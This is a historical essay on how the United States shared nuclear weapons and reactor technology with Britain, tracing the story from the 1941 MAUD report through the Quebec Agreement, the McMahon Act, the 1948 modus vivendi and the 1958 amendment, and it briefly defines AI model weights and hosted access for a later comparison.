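# Nuclear and Defense Technology Sharing Among Close Allies, from the 1958 US–UK Agreement to AUKUS

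## What allies share, and how wartime atomic cooperation began

Governments usually keep their most sensitive military technology even from their allies. The United States has made a few exceptions. Under the Mutual Defense Agreement (MDA) of 1958, it exchanges nuclear weapon design information with Britain. NATO's nuclear sharing arrangements place American bombs in Europe for allied aircraft to carry in a war. AUKUS, the partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021, would give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. Washington has refused comparable help to other allies, and in 2026 a related dispute began over allied access to American artificial intelligence. When does a state give an ally technology that it would deny to everyone else?

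An ally can receive a technology at four levels. The lowest is information about it, such as its weight or fuel, which is not enough to build it. At the second level, the ally can use the technology, but the supplier keeps custody and must consent to its use. At the third, the ally possesses a sealed finished article that it can operate without opening. The highest level is the knowledge to make the technology, passed on through instructions and practical help. The MDA reaches this highest level, NATO sharing relies on custody, and AUKUS centres on a sealed reactor, with enough information to run it safely. Allies can also share different parts of the same weapon at different levels under one arrangement, as they did in the wartime project.

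### Nuclear and AI terms

A fission weapon releases energy by splitting heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron splits a nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which split others. Above a certain quantity of material, called the critical mass, this chain reaction multiplies into an explosion. The material can be uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only about one part in 140 of natural uranium, so a bomb program has to enrich the uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235. Plutonium is almost absent from nature, as the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Science at Hanford* explains, but reactors can produce it from uranium. Either route requires an industrial plant far larger and more expensive than the bomb itself, so allies have quarrelled over the plants at least as much as over weapon designs.

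A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to make light nuclei fuse, which releases much more energy. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, fuses easily, and designers also add small amounts of it to fission weapons to make them more powerful. Half of any stock of tritium decays in about twelve years, so a nuclear state needs a steady supply. A submarine reactor uses the heat from controlled fission to make steam for the turbines. Because the reactor needs no air, the submarine can stay submerged for months. American and British naval reactors burn very highly enriched uranium, the same kind of material used in bombs, and in the newest designs one load of fuel lasts for the life of the submarine.

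A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Its model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up the trained model, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. Customers with hosted access use the model on the developer's computers without ever receiving the file, and the developer can cut them off at any time.

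### Britain's lead and how it lost it

Britain, the first ally to need atomic help from the United States, began ahead of it. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists at Birmingham University, predicted that a fairly small mass of pure uranium-235 would support an explosive chain reaction, and they outlined a way to assemble it in a bomb. The British government set up a group of scientists, code-named MAUD, to examine the idea. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee (1941) reported that a bomb with some 25 pounds of active material would equal an estimated 1,800 tons of TNT. It also estimated that a plant costing about £5 million could supply three bombs a month, and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee recommended closer collaboration with the United States, especially on experiments.

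Churchill approved the project before the official recommendations reached him, according to *The British Mission* (Fakley, 1983), a short history by a British defence official who drew on the work of the official historian Margaret Gowing. A new directorate with the deliberately dull name of Tube Alloys took charge of the work. The report mattered just as much in Washington. Vannevar Bush, who directed American defence research, received a draft days after a disappointing study by the US National Academy of Sciences, and the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* credits the British document with helping to bring about a turning point in the American effort.

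Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, but the British responded coolly. Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, attributes this to their belief that they were ahead in the science and to an imperial outlook that kept them from seeing the economic realities. The British also feared depending on an ally. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had warned that whoever owned an enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. However much he trusted a neighbour, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy".

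A year later Britain had little left to bargain with. It had neither the steel nor the skilled men for even a pilot separation plant, and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, called its early research "a dwindling asset". By the time he offered written proposals for deeper cooperation in August 1942, the US Army had taken over the American project under General Leslie Groves, whose security rules cut the exchange to almost nothing. Fakley reports that substantial exchange continued only on heavy water, which some reactors need, and on gaseous diffusion, an enrichment method that forces uranium gas through very fine barriers. By then, he suggests, the Americans probably no longer expected a useful contribution from Britain. Piccolo (2022), in the Los Alamos laboratory article *A partnership between countries that endures today*, writes that the Americans also held back because they worried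 about how Britain would use the knowledge commercially after the war.

The British concluded that an independent program could not affect the war in Europe. Churchill pressed Roosevelt to resume cooperation through the first half of 1943, and in July Bush and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, came to London and cleared up several misunderstandings with him. Britain then drafted terms that addressed the American worry about commercial interests. It could offer scientists and a promise to stay out of commercial uses, and cooperation resumed on roughly that basis.

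### The Quebec Agreement, clause by clause

Roosevelt and Churchill secretly approved the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August. It consists of a preamble and five articles. The preamble says that pooling brains and resources would finish the bomb sooner, and that building duplicate plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste wartime effort. Because the two countries had avoided this duplication, most of the expense had fallen on the United States.

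In the first, the two governments promise never to use the weapon against each other. In the second, they promise not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent, which on paper gave Britain a veto over American bombs. The governments observed this requirement at least formally. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record Field Marshal Wilson telling the Americans on 4 July 1945 that his government concurred in using the weapon against Japan.

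The third article restricts onward transfer, which means passing on to a third country what one has received. Neither side may tell third parties anything about Tube Alloys without the other's consent. This gave each partner a veto, whereas in most later arrangements only the supplier has one.

The fourth was a concession Britain made to be readmitted to the atomic project. Because the United States carried the burden of production, Britain accepted that the President would set the terms on which Britain could share in any postwar industrial or commercial advantages, including those from civil atomic power. Churchill "expressly disclaims any interest" in these advantages beyond what the President considered fair and just.

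The fifth set up the machinery. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian would agree the program of work, allocate scarce materials and settle questions of interpretation. The article then grades the flow of information:

- Committee members and their immediate technical advisers would exchange everything.
- Scientists of the two countries working on the same part of the research would have "full and effective interchange" with one another.
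- On the design, construction and operation of large plants, information would pass only under ad hoc arrangements, which the committee had to approve, and only as far as these helped to finish the project at the earliest moment.

That last rule had the greatest consequences, because it tied the sharing of plant knowledge to the speed of a wartime project and so offered little to an ally that wanted to build its own plants afterward. The agreement has no expiry date and, apart from the commercial clause, no specific terms for peacetime. Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum of the following decade, took the narrow view that the agreement's sole object was to complete the weapon as early as possible during the war. The text was also slow to reach the public. The treaty entry for the UK Parliament's *Articles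 of agreement governing collaboration* (1943) lists its printing as a government paper under 1954.

### What British scientists learned

When the exchange resumed, the scale of the American effort astonished the British. Its estimated total cost had already passed a billion dollars, while Britain spent about half a million pounds in 1943. James Chadwick, the physicist who advised the British members of the committee, concluded that Britain should drop any wartime project at home and send its people to America.

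About 35 of them joined Ernest Lawrence's team at Berkeley, which separated uranium electromagnetically, and Fakley describes them as completely integrated. Others joined the gaseous diffusion work but had all left by the autumn of 1944. At Los Alamos, where the bomb was developed, the team had only 19 members, but six of them headed joint groups. Frisch led the group that first demonstrated the critical mass of uranium-235. James Tuck suggested the explosive lenses, shaped charges that squeeze a core evenly from all sides, which helped make the implosion bomb work. William Penney, who later led Britain's own weapons program, calculated the height at which the bombs should explode over Japan. Egon Bretscher worked on early ideas for a fusion weapon.

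So the British came home knowing a great deal about how to design and assemble a bomb, but much less about how to make the plutonium for one. The Americans had kept them out of the Los Alamos groups that prepared plutonium and studied its chemistry and metallurgy, and almost entirely out of Hanford, the Washington State site whose reactors produced it. The Department of Energy's later history, *Manhattan Project* (2010), says British scientists went to every facility, but *Conant on the role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012), an article on a blog about nuclear secrecy, specifies that Chadwick visited Hanford once. It adds that the British still learned much about plutonium through their work at Los Alamos. In terms of the four levels, they had most of the knowledge needed to make the weapon, but little more than general information about the plutonium plants.

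It is hard to say how much the Americans got in return. Groves often praised the British contribution but added that the United States could have managed without it. Fakley, who is not a neutral judge, concedes that no objective measure exists but thinks the benefit to Britain is undisputed. Canada fared worse. It supplied raw material and built laboratories at Montreal and Chalk River, but Groves more or less excluded it from American information.

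### Hyde Park and the hopes of 1945

Churchill wanted atomic cooperation to continue after the war, and Roosevelt agreed to this in September 1944 at his home in Hyde Park, New York. The two men initialled an aide-mémoire, a short record of their conversation. The first paragraph rejected telling the world about the bomb with a view to international control, and said that the weapon might perhaps, "after mature consideration", be used against the Japanese. The second said that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". The third, which appears in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, ordered inquiries into Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had urged both leaders to be more open, to make sure that he leaked nothing to the Russians.

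On its face, the second paragraph gave Britain nearly everything that Quebec had left open, but it bound almost nobody. Brown writes that Roosevelt told no member of his government about the paper and that it "proved to be a dead letter". After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text, and Stimson had to ask the British for one. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill enclosed a photograph of the document, which a trusted officer had brought out by air.

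British leaders were still optimistic in public. In August, *Statement by Prime Minister Attlee and Former Prime Minister Churchill* (Attlee and Churchill, 1945) called the smooth working of the 1943 arrangements "a happy augury for our future relations". But once the war ended, American officials privately told the British that the supply of information must stop until the two sides had made new arrangements. Britain had begun contingency plans for producing plutonium by September, so it needed the plant knowledge it was now losing access to. Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill as Prime Minister in July, went to Washington in November to revive cooperation.

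The Americans had prepared late. According to the Department of Energy history of the project, Secretary of State James Byrnes asked Bush for a policy paper only about a week before the talks opened. Bush thought the whole international side of the matter was then "in a thoroughly chaotic condition". The meeting produced two documents with conflicting aims on successive days.

On 15 November, in *The President's News Conference Following the Signing of a Joint Declaration*, Truman (1945) read out the public declaration he had signed with Attlee and Mackenzie King, the Canadian Prime Minister. The three leaders accepted that "no single nation can in fact have a monopoly" of atomic weapons and called for a United Nations commission to control atomic energy. They offered to exchange basic science with any nation that would reciprocate. They would withhold detailed industrial know-how until there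 were enforceable safeguards against military use, because bomb-making depends largely on the same processes as industrial use.

The next day the same three leaders signed a private three-sentence memorandum saying they wanted "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy" among their countries. They agreed to keep the Combined Policy Committee and the Combined Development Trust, the joint body that had bought up uranium ore since 1944, and asked the committee to recommend suitable arrangements. General Groves and Sir John Anderson had meanwhile drafted the main points of a new agreement. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* from December record Robert Patterson, by then Secretary of War, saying that the new agreement would completely replace the Quebec terms, including the paragraph on commercial uses.

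Britain therefore ended 1945 expecting much from the United States. Attlee later told Truman that full and effective cooperation had to mean at least a full exchange of information and a fair division of the ore. The British had given up their own wartime project, so plant experience had built up in America, and they thought they had earned access to it.

The phrase "full and effective" could be read more narrowly. In the Quebec text it described the exchange of scientific research, while a separate and stricter rule governed the plants. The November memorandum repeated the phrase but left out the distinction. Truman took it to cover only basic science. Mackenzie King declined to take Attlee's side, and Acheson (1946), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, saw the Canadians' carefully worded letter as a way to avoid interpreting the memorandum at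 all.

The British had the better case on the history of the joint effort, and probably on the plain meaning of "full". But the memorandum only recorded a desire and left the substance to a committee, which is weak support for a claim to reactor designs. *Control of Atomic Weapons*, in Truman's memoirs, reprints the reply he sent Attlee in April 1946. Truman wrote that nobody had told him the memorandum would oblige the United States to help build another country's atomic plant, and that he would not have signed it if they had. He also did not want it said that he had made such a deal the morning after calling for international control.

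## The McMahon Act and the cut-off of Britain

While Truman and Attlee disputed what they had signed, Congress was writing a law that made the dispute largely irrelevant. War Department lawyers drafted the first bill, May-Johnson, which reached Congress in October 1945 and would have kept strict secrecy and a large military role in atomic energy. Scientists from the wartime project lobbied against it, and Truman dropped his support. On 20 December Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, introduced a rival bill. Wellerstein (2013), in *Liminal 1946*, compares it to a bill the scientists would have written themselves, with civilian control and much less secrecy.

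McMahon's draft let basic scientific information circulate freely and restricted only the related technical information. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of American secrecy rules, the draft classed results as basic science, separate from "the processes or techniques of accomplishing them". A physicist could have told a British colleague that a separation method worked, but could not have handed over the plant drawings. Even this draft would therefore have withheld the plant knowledge that Britain most needed.

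Testimony at the hearings undermined the distinction. One witness told the senators that basic science and practical know-how run into one another "in indescribable confusion". By Senator Johnson's summary, the physicists had told the committee that nobody could separate the peaceful uses of atomic energy from the military ones, and that a country that used uranium for power would be about 75 percent of the way to a weapon.

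In February 1946 the press reported that a Soviet spy ring had been operating in Canada. In April the Senate committee rewrote the bill, giving the military a formal liaison committee and creating the category of Restricted Data. The title of Section 10 changed from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information", as Brown notes. The Senate passed the bill in June. The House then added FBI investigations of everyone with access to Restricted Data and raised the maximum penalty to death. Truman signed the bill on 1 August.

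### What the Act prohibited

The McMahon Act, formally the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, defined Restricted Data as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with all data on producing fissionable material or using it to generate power. It exempted only what the new five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission judged safe to publish. Because the definition depends on subject matter, information can be restricted without an official classifying it. A new calculation about a plutonium reactor is Restricted Data from the moment someone makes it, even in a private laboratory. Specialists call such information "born classified".

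Section 10 also banned the "exchange of information with other nations" about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective and enforceable international safeguards existed. Weapons data fell under the criminal clauses and the Commission's general duty to control Restricted Data in the interest of "the common defense and security". This wording left a small gap, since officials could argue, as they did in 1948, that a particular exchange made the United States safer.

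The Act also barred the Commission from giving fissionable material to any foreign government, and barred anyone from exporting it or taking part, even indirectly, in producing it abroad. It made no exception for allies, but a later treaty approved by the Senate, or a later international agreement approved by Congress, would override it. The Quebec Agreement and the November memorandum both predated the Act, and neither had Senate or congressional approval.

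Brown writes that communicating Restricted Data became punishable by death, but the penalties were more graduated than that:

- For communicating the data with intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation, the penalty was death or life imprisonment, or else a fine of up to $20,000, up to twenty years in prison, or both. A court could impose death or life only if the jury recommended it and the offender had intended to injure the United States. The same penalties applied to acquiring the data, or to tampering with or destroying it, with either intent.
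- For communicating the data with reason to believe that someone would use it to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation, the penalty was a fine of up to $10,000, up to ten years in prison, or both.

An American who gave Britain reactor drawings out of friendship therefore risked twenty years in prison, though not execution.

### Why Congress shut out an ally

The spy case had the clearest effect on the bill's text. While the bill was still in the Senate committee, news broke that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the wartime Montreal laboratory, had passed information to the Soviet Union. Wellerstein thinks the scare changed the minds of McMahon and his colleagues. Its political effect was out of proportion to the damage. Groves was not very worried, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered really important. According to Wellerstein,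 Groves leaked the story to the press, and the leak badly hurt the campaign against secrecy.

But the cut-off had begun before the Act. According to Arneson, negotiations in the Combined Policy Committee ended in April 1946 without a new agreement. The American members had objected that Article 102 of the United Nations Charter would require them to register a new arrangement, and that publicity could harm the UN talks on international control. They also doubted that they should help build plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain. Congress gave legal force to a refusal the executive had already made, which made it much harder to reverse.

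Hopes for international control explain why the ban was written to last only until enforceable safeguards were in place. Attlee had helped to write that condition for other countries in the November declaration, and Congress now applied it to Britain. The ban might have been short if the United Nations had agreed on a system of control. But by September 1946 Bernard Baruch, the chief American negotiator, was telling Truman that no agreement was in sight, and the temporary ban became open-ended.

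A more forgiving explanation is that Congress did not know it was cancelling the Quebec Agreement, which was secret. A reader's comment under Wellerstein's article repeats, without a source, the story that McMahon later said he would have framed the Act differently had he known. He might have, but a better-informed Congress could just as easily have written a harsher law. The parts of the wartime arrangements that the administration had to disclose to Congress in 1947 were unlikely to win sympathy for Britain. They included a British right to consent to the use of the bomb, and Britain was also receiving half the uranium from the Belgian Congo while the American program ran short.

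### Uranium for information

In January 1947, Attlee's government decided to build a British bomb without waiting for Washington to reconsider. It made the decision at a secret meeting of ministers that left out the main economic ministers. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, won the argument by saying that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly". Lord Portal, the wartime chief of the air staff, led the work in a special section of the Ministry of Supply.

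Later that year the Americans needed uranium ore from Britain. The two countries had split new ore equally under an interim arrangement of July 1946, and stocks were piling up in Britain while the American program could not meet its requirements. Attlee had already complained that the Americans cooperated readily on raw materials, where they gained, and much less where Britain would gain. According to a State Department record, U.S. officials preparing for new talks did not want to use European aid as leverage to get uranium, and they agreed not to offer information in exchange for ore. In practice, the committee settled the questions of ore and information at the same meeting.

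The British delegates arrived with Cabinet orders not to ship any of their stockpile. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the program for Congress, that the Americans had persuaded the delegates by arguing that no part of the Western world could feel secure if American bomb production suffered. The delegates took this argument to London and returned ready to agree.

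The result was the modus vivendi of 7 January 1948, a working arrangement among the United States, Britain and Canada. It cancelled all earlier atomic agreements among the three governments, except the public declaration of 1945 and a few agreements on matters such as patents and ore purchasing. Its text appears in the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1948).

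| Subject | Before | Under the modus vivendi |
|---|---|---|
| Using the bomb against others | Britain and the United States needed each other's consent | Neither needed consent |
| Britain's commercial use of atomic energy | The President set the terms | No such limit |
| Uranium ore | Equal split of new ore | All Congo ore to the United States in 1948 and 1949, and British stocks if it still ran short |
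| Technical information | No working agreement after the war | Exchange in agreed areas, within each country's laws |
| Onward transfer | Only with the partner's consent | Only after consulting the partners |

The Americans cared most about the ore. They put their requirement at 2,547 tons a year, and one official said that without the deal the Commission would have had to close some of its operations. Britain had about 3,200 tons in stock. The agreed British requirement to the end of 1949 was 2,030 tons: 600 to load two reactors, 770 in the production pipeline and 660 in reserve.

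The exchange of information covered nine areas. Lovett assured the Joint Committee that it was "heavily loaded in our favor" and that the Americans stood to learn more than they gave. He may have exaggerated, since he was trying to win over legislators who distrusted the deal, but it did favour the United States. The arrangement was deliberately not a treaty, so it did not need a Senate vote, but it also could not override the McMahon Act. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, pointed out that each topic would need checking against the law. Arneson later conceded that the United States had been more restrictive in practice than Britain would have liked.

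Britain gained release from the commercial clause of the Quebec Agreement and secured ore for its own reactors. The committee also recognised Britain's right to share some information with Commonwealth countries, including the design of a small research reactor with New Zealand. The loss of the British say over the bomb soon looked more serious. During the Berlin airlift later in 1948, American aircraft that might one day carry atomic bombs arrived at British bases, and no explicit formula governed their use. When Attlee went to Washington during the Korean War to seek reassurance, Truman was ready to promise to obtain British consent, but Dean Acheson, his Secretary of State, held him back.

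None of this was visible to the British public. When a member of Parliament asked in October 1949 what agreements existed on the bomb, the minister answered that cooperation rested on committee arrangements and "is not regulated by formal agreements" (Hansard, 1949).

### Fuchs and the end of the integration talks

On 19 March 1948 a British diplomat, Donald Maclean, told the State Department that Britain had been working on atomic weapons since the beginning of 1947. The British government announced the work in the House of Commons in May. The news intensified an argument in Washington over how much to share with Britain, especially about plutonium. Defense officials already doubted that Britain was a safe place for atomic plants. The argument was still going on more than a year later, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

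With the American monopoly gone, Britain pressed for complete collaboration, including on weapons. But the United States had already obtained what it wanted from the modus vivendi, and Brown judged the prospect of a joint program to be small. That prospect disappeared in February 1950 with the exposure of Klaus Fuchs, the head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos during the war, confessed to giving the Soviet Union information on fission and thermonuclear bombs. Acheson wrote that the talks went back to "a deep freezer from which they did not emerge in my time".

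More cases followed. Bruno Pontecorvo, who had worked with both Nunn May and Fuchs, disappeared to the Soviet Union in October 1950. Maclean, who had handled atomic affairs at the Washington embassy from 1944 to 1948, defected in 1951. He had been one of the main channels for the exchange and had given the State Department the news of the British bomb. American officials even took Nunn May's early release from prison, around the end of 1952, as proof that the British were soft on communism.

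The doubts about British vetting had a basis in fact, but withholding more secrets from Britain could not recover those Fuchs had already given away. The United States had security failures too, as the Rosenberg case showed. Britain tightened its checks, and Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, told the Commission's scientific advisers that the British now fully investigated the backgrounds of new applicants and had agreed to investigate everyone already in the program. He still thought exchanges with them would be very difficult in the atmosphere at the time.

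### The amendments of 1951 and 1954

Congress made a narrow opening on 30 October 1951. *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed the Commission to share Restricted Data on refining uranium, developing reactors and producing fissionable material, which was the plant knowledge Britain had sought since 1945. The design and fabrication of weapons remained off limits. Every arrangement also had to pass a series of checks:

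- The Commission had to agree unanimously that the exchange would substantially promote the common defense and security without endangering it.
- It had to keep the data to the minimum that the purpose required, and to find the recipient's security standards adequate. No country that threatened American security could qualify.
- The President had to approve in writing, on a written recommendation from the National Security Council, after weighing the sensitivity of the data and the recipient's safeguards.
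- The Joint Committee had to have full details for thirty days while Congress was in session.

Any one commissioner could therefore stop an exchange, and after the spy cases the finding on security standards was a serious obstacle for Britain.

Congress replaced the McMahon Act on 30 August 1954. President Eisenhower had proposed his Atoms for Peace program the previous December, and American companies wanted to build power reactors. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* identifies a change in the law's basic assumption. Congress had treated help with reactors as help with weapons in 1946, but now it would let other countries have reactors and rely on safeguards to prevent military use. This meant accepting some risk that a recipient would build a bomb.

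Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, the government could make formal agreements for cooperation with another nation or a regional defense organization. Congress also let the Commission declassify information if publication posed no "undue risk" to the common defense and security, where previously it had to show that publication would do no harm. Data on the military use of weapons could move into a separate category, later called Formerly Restricted Data, which officers could see with an ordinary military clearance. This prepared the way for limited sharing with NATO allies, but Britain could not receive weapon design information until the 1958 amendment. Brown argues that Eisenhower's reforms brought Britain few practical benefits, partly because Lewis Strauss, the President's adviser on atomic affairs, was less willing to share than Eisenhower was.

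### Did denial work?

Britain exploded a plutonium device in October 1952, five years and nine months after the secret decision to build one. The United States had needed about three years from the Army's takeover of its project to its first test. The cut-off explains part of that difference, because British scientists had to solve again problems that the Americans had solved by 1945, but nobody can say how large a part. Britain was close to bankruptcy after the war, and it would have been short of money and skilled people even with a full set of American drawings. American weapons also kept advancing, and a month after the British test the United States set off a thermonuclear explosion.

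The best argument for the Act is that it protected knowledge of the plants that produced uranium and plutonium for bombs. Groves had testified that obtaining these materials was harder than building the bomb, so withholding plant knowledge should slow a newcomer more than withholding weapon designs. The Act probably did slow Britain, but it did not stop the Soviet Union, which had spies and started its first experimental reactor on Christmas Day 1946.

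Britain already wanted a bomb before the Act passed, and had begun planning for plutonium almost a year earlier. Brown attributes the program to fear of the Soviet Union, distrust of the United States and a desire to remain a great power. The Act deepened that distrust and left Britain with no alternative to building its own plants. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he doubted that Britain needed an independent bomb program and said it should have "the art rather than the article". Lord Cherwell, still his adviser, soon persuaded him that Britain could not rely exclusively on the Americans, which was easy to argue after a decade of interrupted cooperation.

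For Britain, then, the charge of duplication and resentment is the stronger one. The United States delayed the British bomb by a few years at most, and that bomb posed little danger to it. The effect on less advanced countries is harder to judge. Belgium had supplied the Congo ore under a wartime promise of a share in any commercial use. In 1948 the United States offered it talks on medical and research isotopes, within the limits of American law, and warned it about communists in its atomic program. By the early 1950s the Belgians were turning to Norway for heavy water and to France for know-how. Participants in Dean's discussion with his advisers complained that American policy was forcing other countries to develop atomic technology for themselves.

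## Why the United States reopened cooperation in 1957–58

When Congress replaced the McMahon Act in 1954, it kept the ban on giving any ally information about the design of atomic weapons. It lifted that ban in July 1958, on terms that only Britain could meet. In between, the American and British governments clashed over Suez, Britain tested hydrogen bombs, and the Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit. Historians still disagree about which of these events changed American policy, but their order rules out some explanations.

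### Suez and its repair

Eisenhower's officials were testing the limits of the 1954 Act well before Suez. In January 1956 Attorney General Herbert Brownell ruled that the administration could legally give Britain information on submarine reactors. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy disputed the administration's reading of the law, but its chairman, Clinton Anderson (1956), wrote to Eisenhower in July that the disagreement came from "honest differences of opinion" and that the negotiators had acted in good faith. He did not object to sharing the design of a small reactor with immediate civilian uses, so the committee was evidently worried about military uses.

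That summer, according to Brown, the US Air Force decided to share some of its targeting plans with the Royal Air Force, whose new long-range bombers were entering service with a few fission bombs. The two governments also agreed tentatively to base American Thor intermediate-range missiles in Britain. Eisenhower favoured closer ties but moved carefully. In *Letter From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Eden*, he agreed with Eden that the world should see how closely the two countries worked together in the military atomic field, but he pointed to "sensitive issues" at home and with other allies.

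The Suez crisis interrupted the talks on targeting and missiles. Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal Company in July 1956, and Britain and France secretly agreed with Israel to attack Egypt. Israel invaded on 29 October, and British and French troops occupied the canal zone days later. Loayza, of Minnesota State University, writes that Eisenhower was angry that his allies had not consulted him and pressed all three into a ceasefire. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, hinted at nuclear retaliation against Britain and France. Within a few weeks, the British had learned that they could not count on American support and that their own bombs did not protect them from Soviet threats.

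Eden resigned in January 1957. His successor, Harold Macmillan, had served alongside Eisenhower in North Africa during the war, and within two weeks Eisenhower invited him to a conference. They met in Bermuda from 21 to 24 March. In a secret annex they agreed to consult each other before taking any initiative on nuclear testing, and to follow a common policy on France's nuclear ambitions. Eisenhower had already restarted technical work on 5 February, when he issued a memorandum on exchanging military reactor information with Britain. By mid-April the two sides had agreed how to do it.

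Suez therefore explains less of the renewed cooperation than its prominence suggests. The crisis delayed cooperation by a few months and gave both leaders a reason to mend relations, but at first they mostly restored what their officials had been negotiating before it.

### Hydrogen bombs and a satellite

Britain had decided in 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb. *The Nuclear Certificate*, a British Academy publication, cites the French thinker Raymond Aron's view that the British were seeking a "certificate of grandeur", much as earlier powers had wanted fleets and colonies. Brown adds that the British also feared American recklessness could start a war that destroyed their cities, and hoped a hydrogen bomb would let them restrain the United States while deterring the Soviet Union.

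Britain tested its designs over the Pacific in the Grapple series. The explosions of 15 May and 19 June 1957 yielded only about 0.3 and 0.2 megatons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT). Both devices were probably thermonuclear but performed badly, though the historians Jan Melissen, Norman Dombey and Eric Grove doubted that they were thermonuclear at all. The test of 8 November, Grapple X, yielded about 1.8 megatons and showed that Britain had a working thermonuclear design.

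On 4 October, five weeks before Grapple X, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch suggested that Soviet rockets would soon be able to carry a warhead to an American city. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, saw Macmillan while passing through London on 9 October and, by one account, suggested that he come to Washington. The next day Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower, asking "What are we going to do about these Russians?" and whether the time had come to pool their efforts. Eisenhower replied, in *Letter From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Macmillan*, that he had "long been an earnest advocate of closer ties".

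In *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, Macmillan then proposed dates and worried about how to explain the visit. He considered using a lecture or a university degree as a pretext, but decided that people would see through it. A major reactor fire at Windscale in north-west England, just after he first wrote to Eisenhower, gave him another reason to worry about appearances. His diary shows that he played down the danger because he feared that full disclosure would alarm Congress and lose him the exchange.

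The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned Eisenhower on 22 October that the British wanted to stress their special relationship at the meeting, while the United States had to show an interest in all its allies. Those allies felt increasingly dependent on nuclear weapons but had little part in decisions about them. Eisenhower asked whether he could stress that the United States and Britain were the only countries producing atomic weapons and were meeting to see how to help the others. Dulles thought it best not to dwell on this monopoly. They still agreed to announce a request to Congress to change the law.

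According to Dulles's note, the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1957), Eisenhower told Macmillan on 24 October that about four applications were so secret that few people in his own government knew of them. He would not share these until he was satisfied that the Soviets knew about them too, and he thought they already knew about two. Macmillan accepted this one limit.

On 25 October, the two leaders declared national self-sufficiency out of date in their *Declaration of Common Purpose by the President and the Prime Minister* (American Presidency Project, 1957). Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act to permit "close and fruitful collaboration" among the scientists and engineers of Britain, the United States "and other friendly countries". But the leaders also said that "the indiscriminate spreading of the capacity to produce" nuclear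 weapons should be prevented. They set up two groups to work out the details. Strauss and Sir Edwin Plowden, the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, led the group on nuclear cooperation, and senior defense officials led the group on missiles and rocketry.

At the final meeting, Eisenhower wanted ambassadors to tell other governments that closer cooperation would serve all the allies, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1957). In London, Macmillan similarly said that the Declaration's main purpose was to establish the interdependence of the free countries (Hansard, *Prime Minister's Visit to Washington*). He would have liked to call it a "Declaration of Inter-Dependence", but that seemed too dramatic.

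### The Joint Committee and the amendment

Eisenhower had promised only to ask, and his officials feared the Joint Committee would refuse. Some of them thought he was too generous towards Britain. But he won over Carl Durham, who now chaired the committee. The British kept out of the argument in public. In April 1958, a member of Parliament asked what the government had done to urge repeal of the McMahon Act. Selwyn Lloyd, the Foreign Secretary, answered that repeal was "a domestic matter for the United States Government" (Hansard 1958). His answer was correct but was not a full account of the previous six months.

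The negotiators also argued about what Britain would give in return. Britain's new reactors at Calder Hall made plutonium for weapons and supplied electricity to the national grid, and the Americans wanted to know more about them. Britain insisted that American companies using the technology pay royalties, but the Pentagon did not want a commercial question in a military agreement.

Dale's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Dulles telling Macmillan in June 1958 that the committee's amendments were satisfactory, "though not quite what we had wanted". Because time was short, the administration had decided that British and American experts should start talking before Congress gave final approval. Eisenhower signed the amendment on 2 July, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defense Agreement the next day.

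Udell (1976), in *Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments*, prints the law in full. It works as a series of gates. Before the United States could give an ally information on the design of atomic weapons, all of these conditions had to hold:

- The President had to determine that the cooperation would promote the common defense and security and would not be an "unreasonable risk" to it. The 1951 amendment had allowed no danger to security at all, so Congress was now willing to accept some risk.
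- The ally had to be taking part with the United States in an international arrangement, and making "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defense.
- The ally had to have made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", and it had to need the information to improve its ability to design, develop or make them.
- The two governments had to conclude a formal agreement in which the ally guaranteed its security standards. It also had to promise not to pass anything to unauthorized persons, or beyond its own jurisdiction, except as the agreement allowed.
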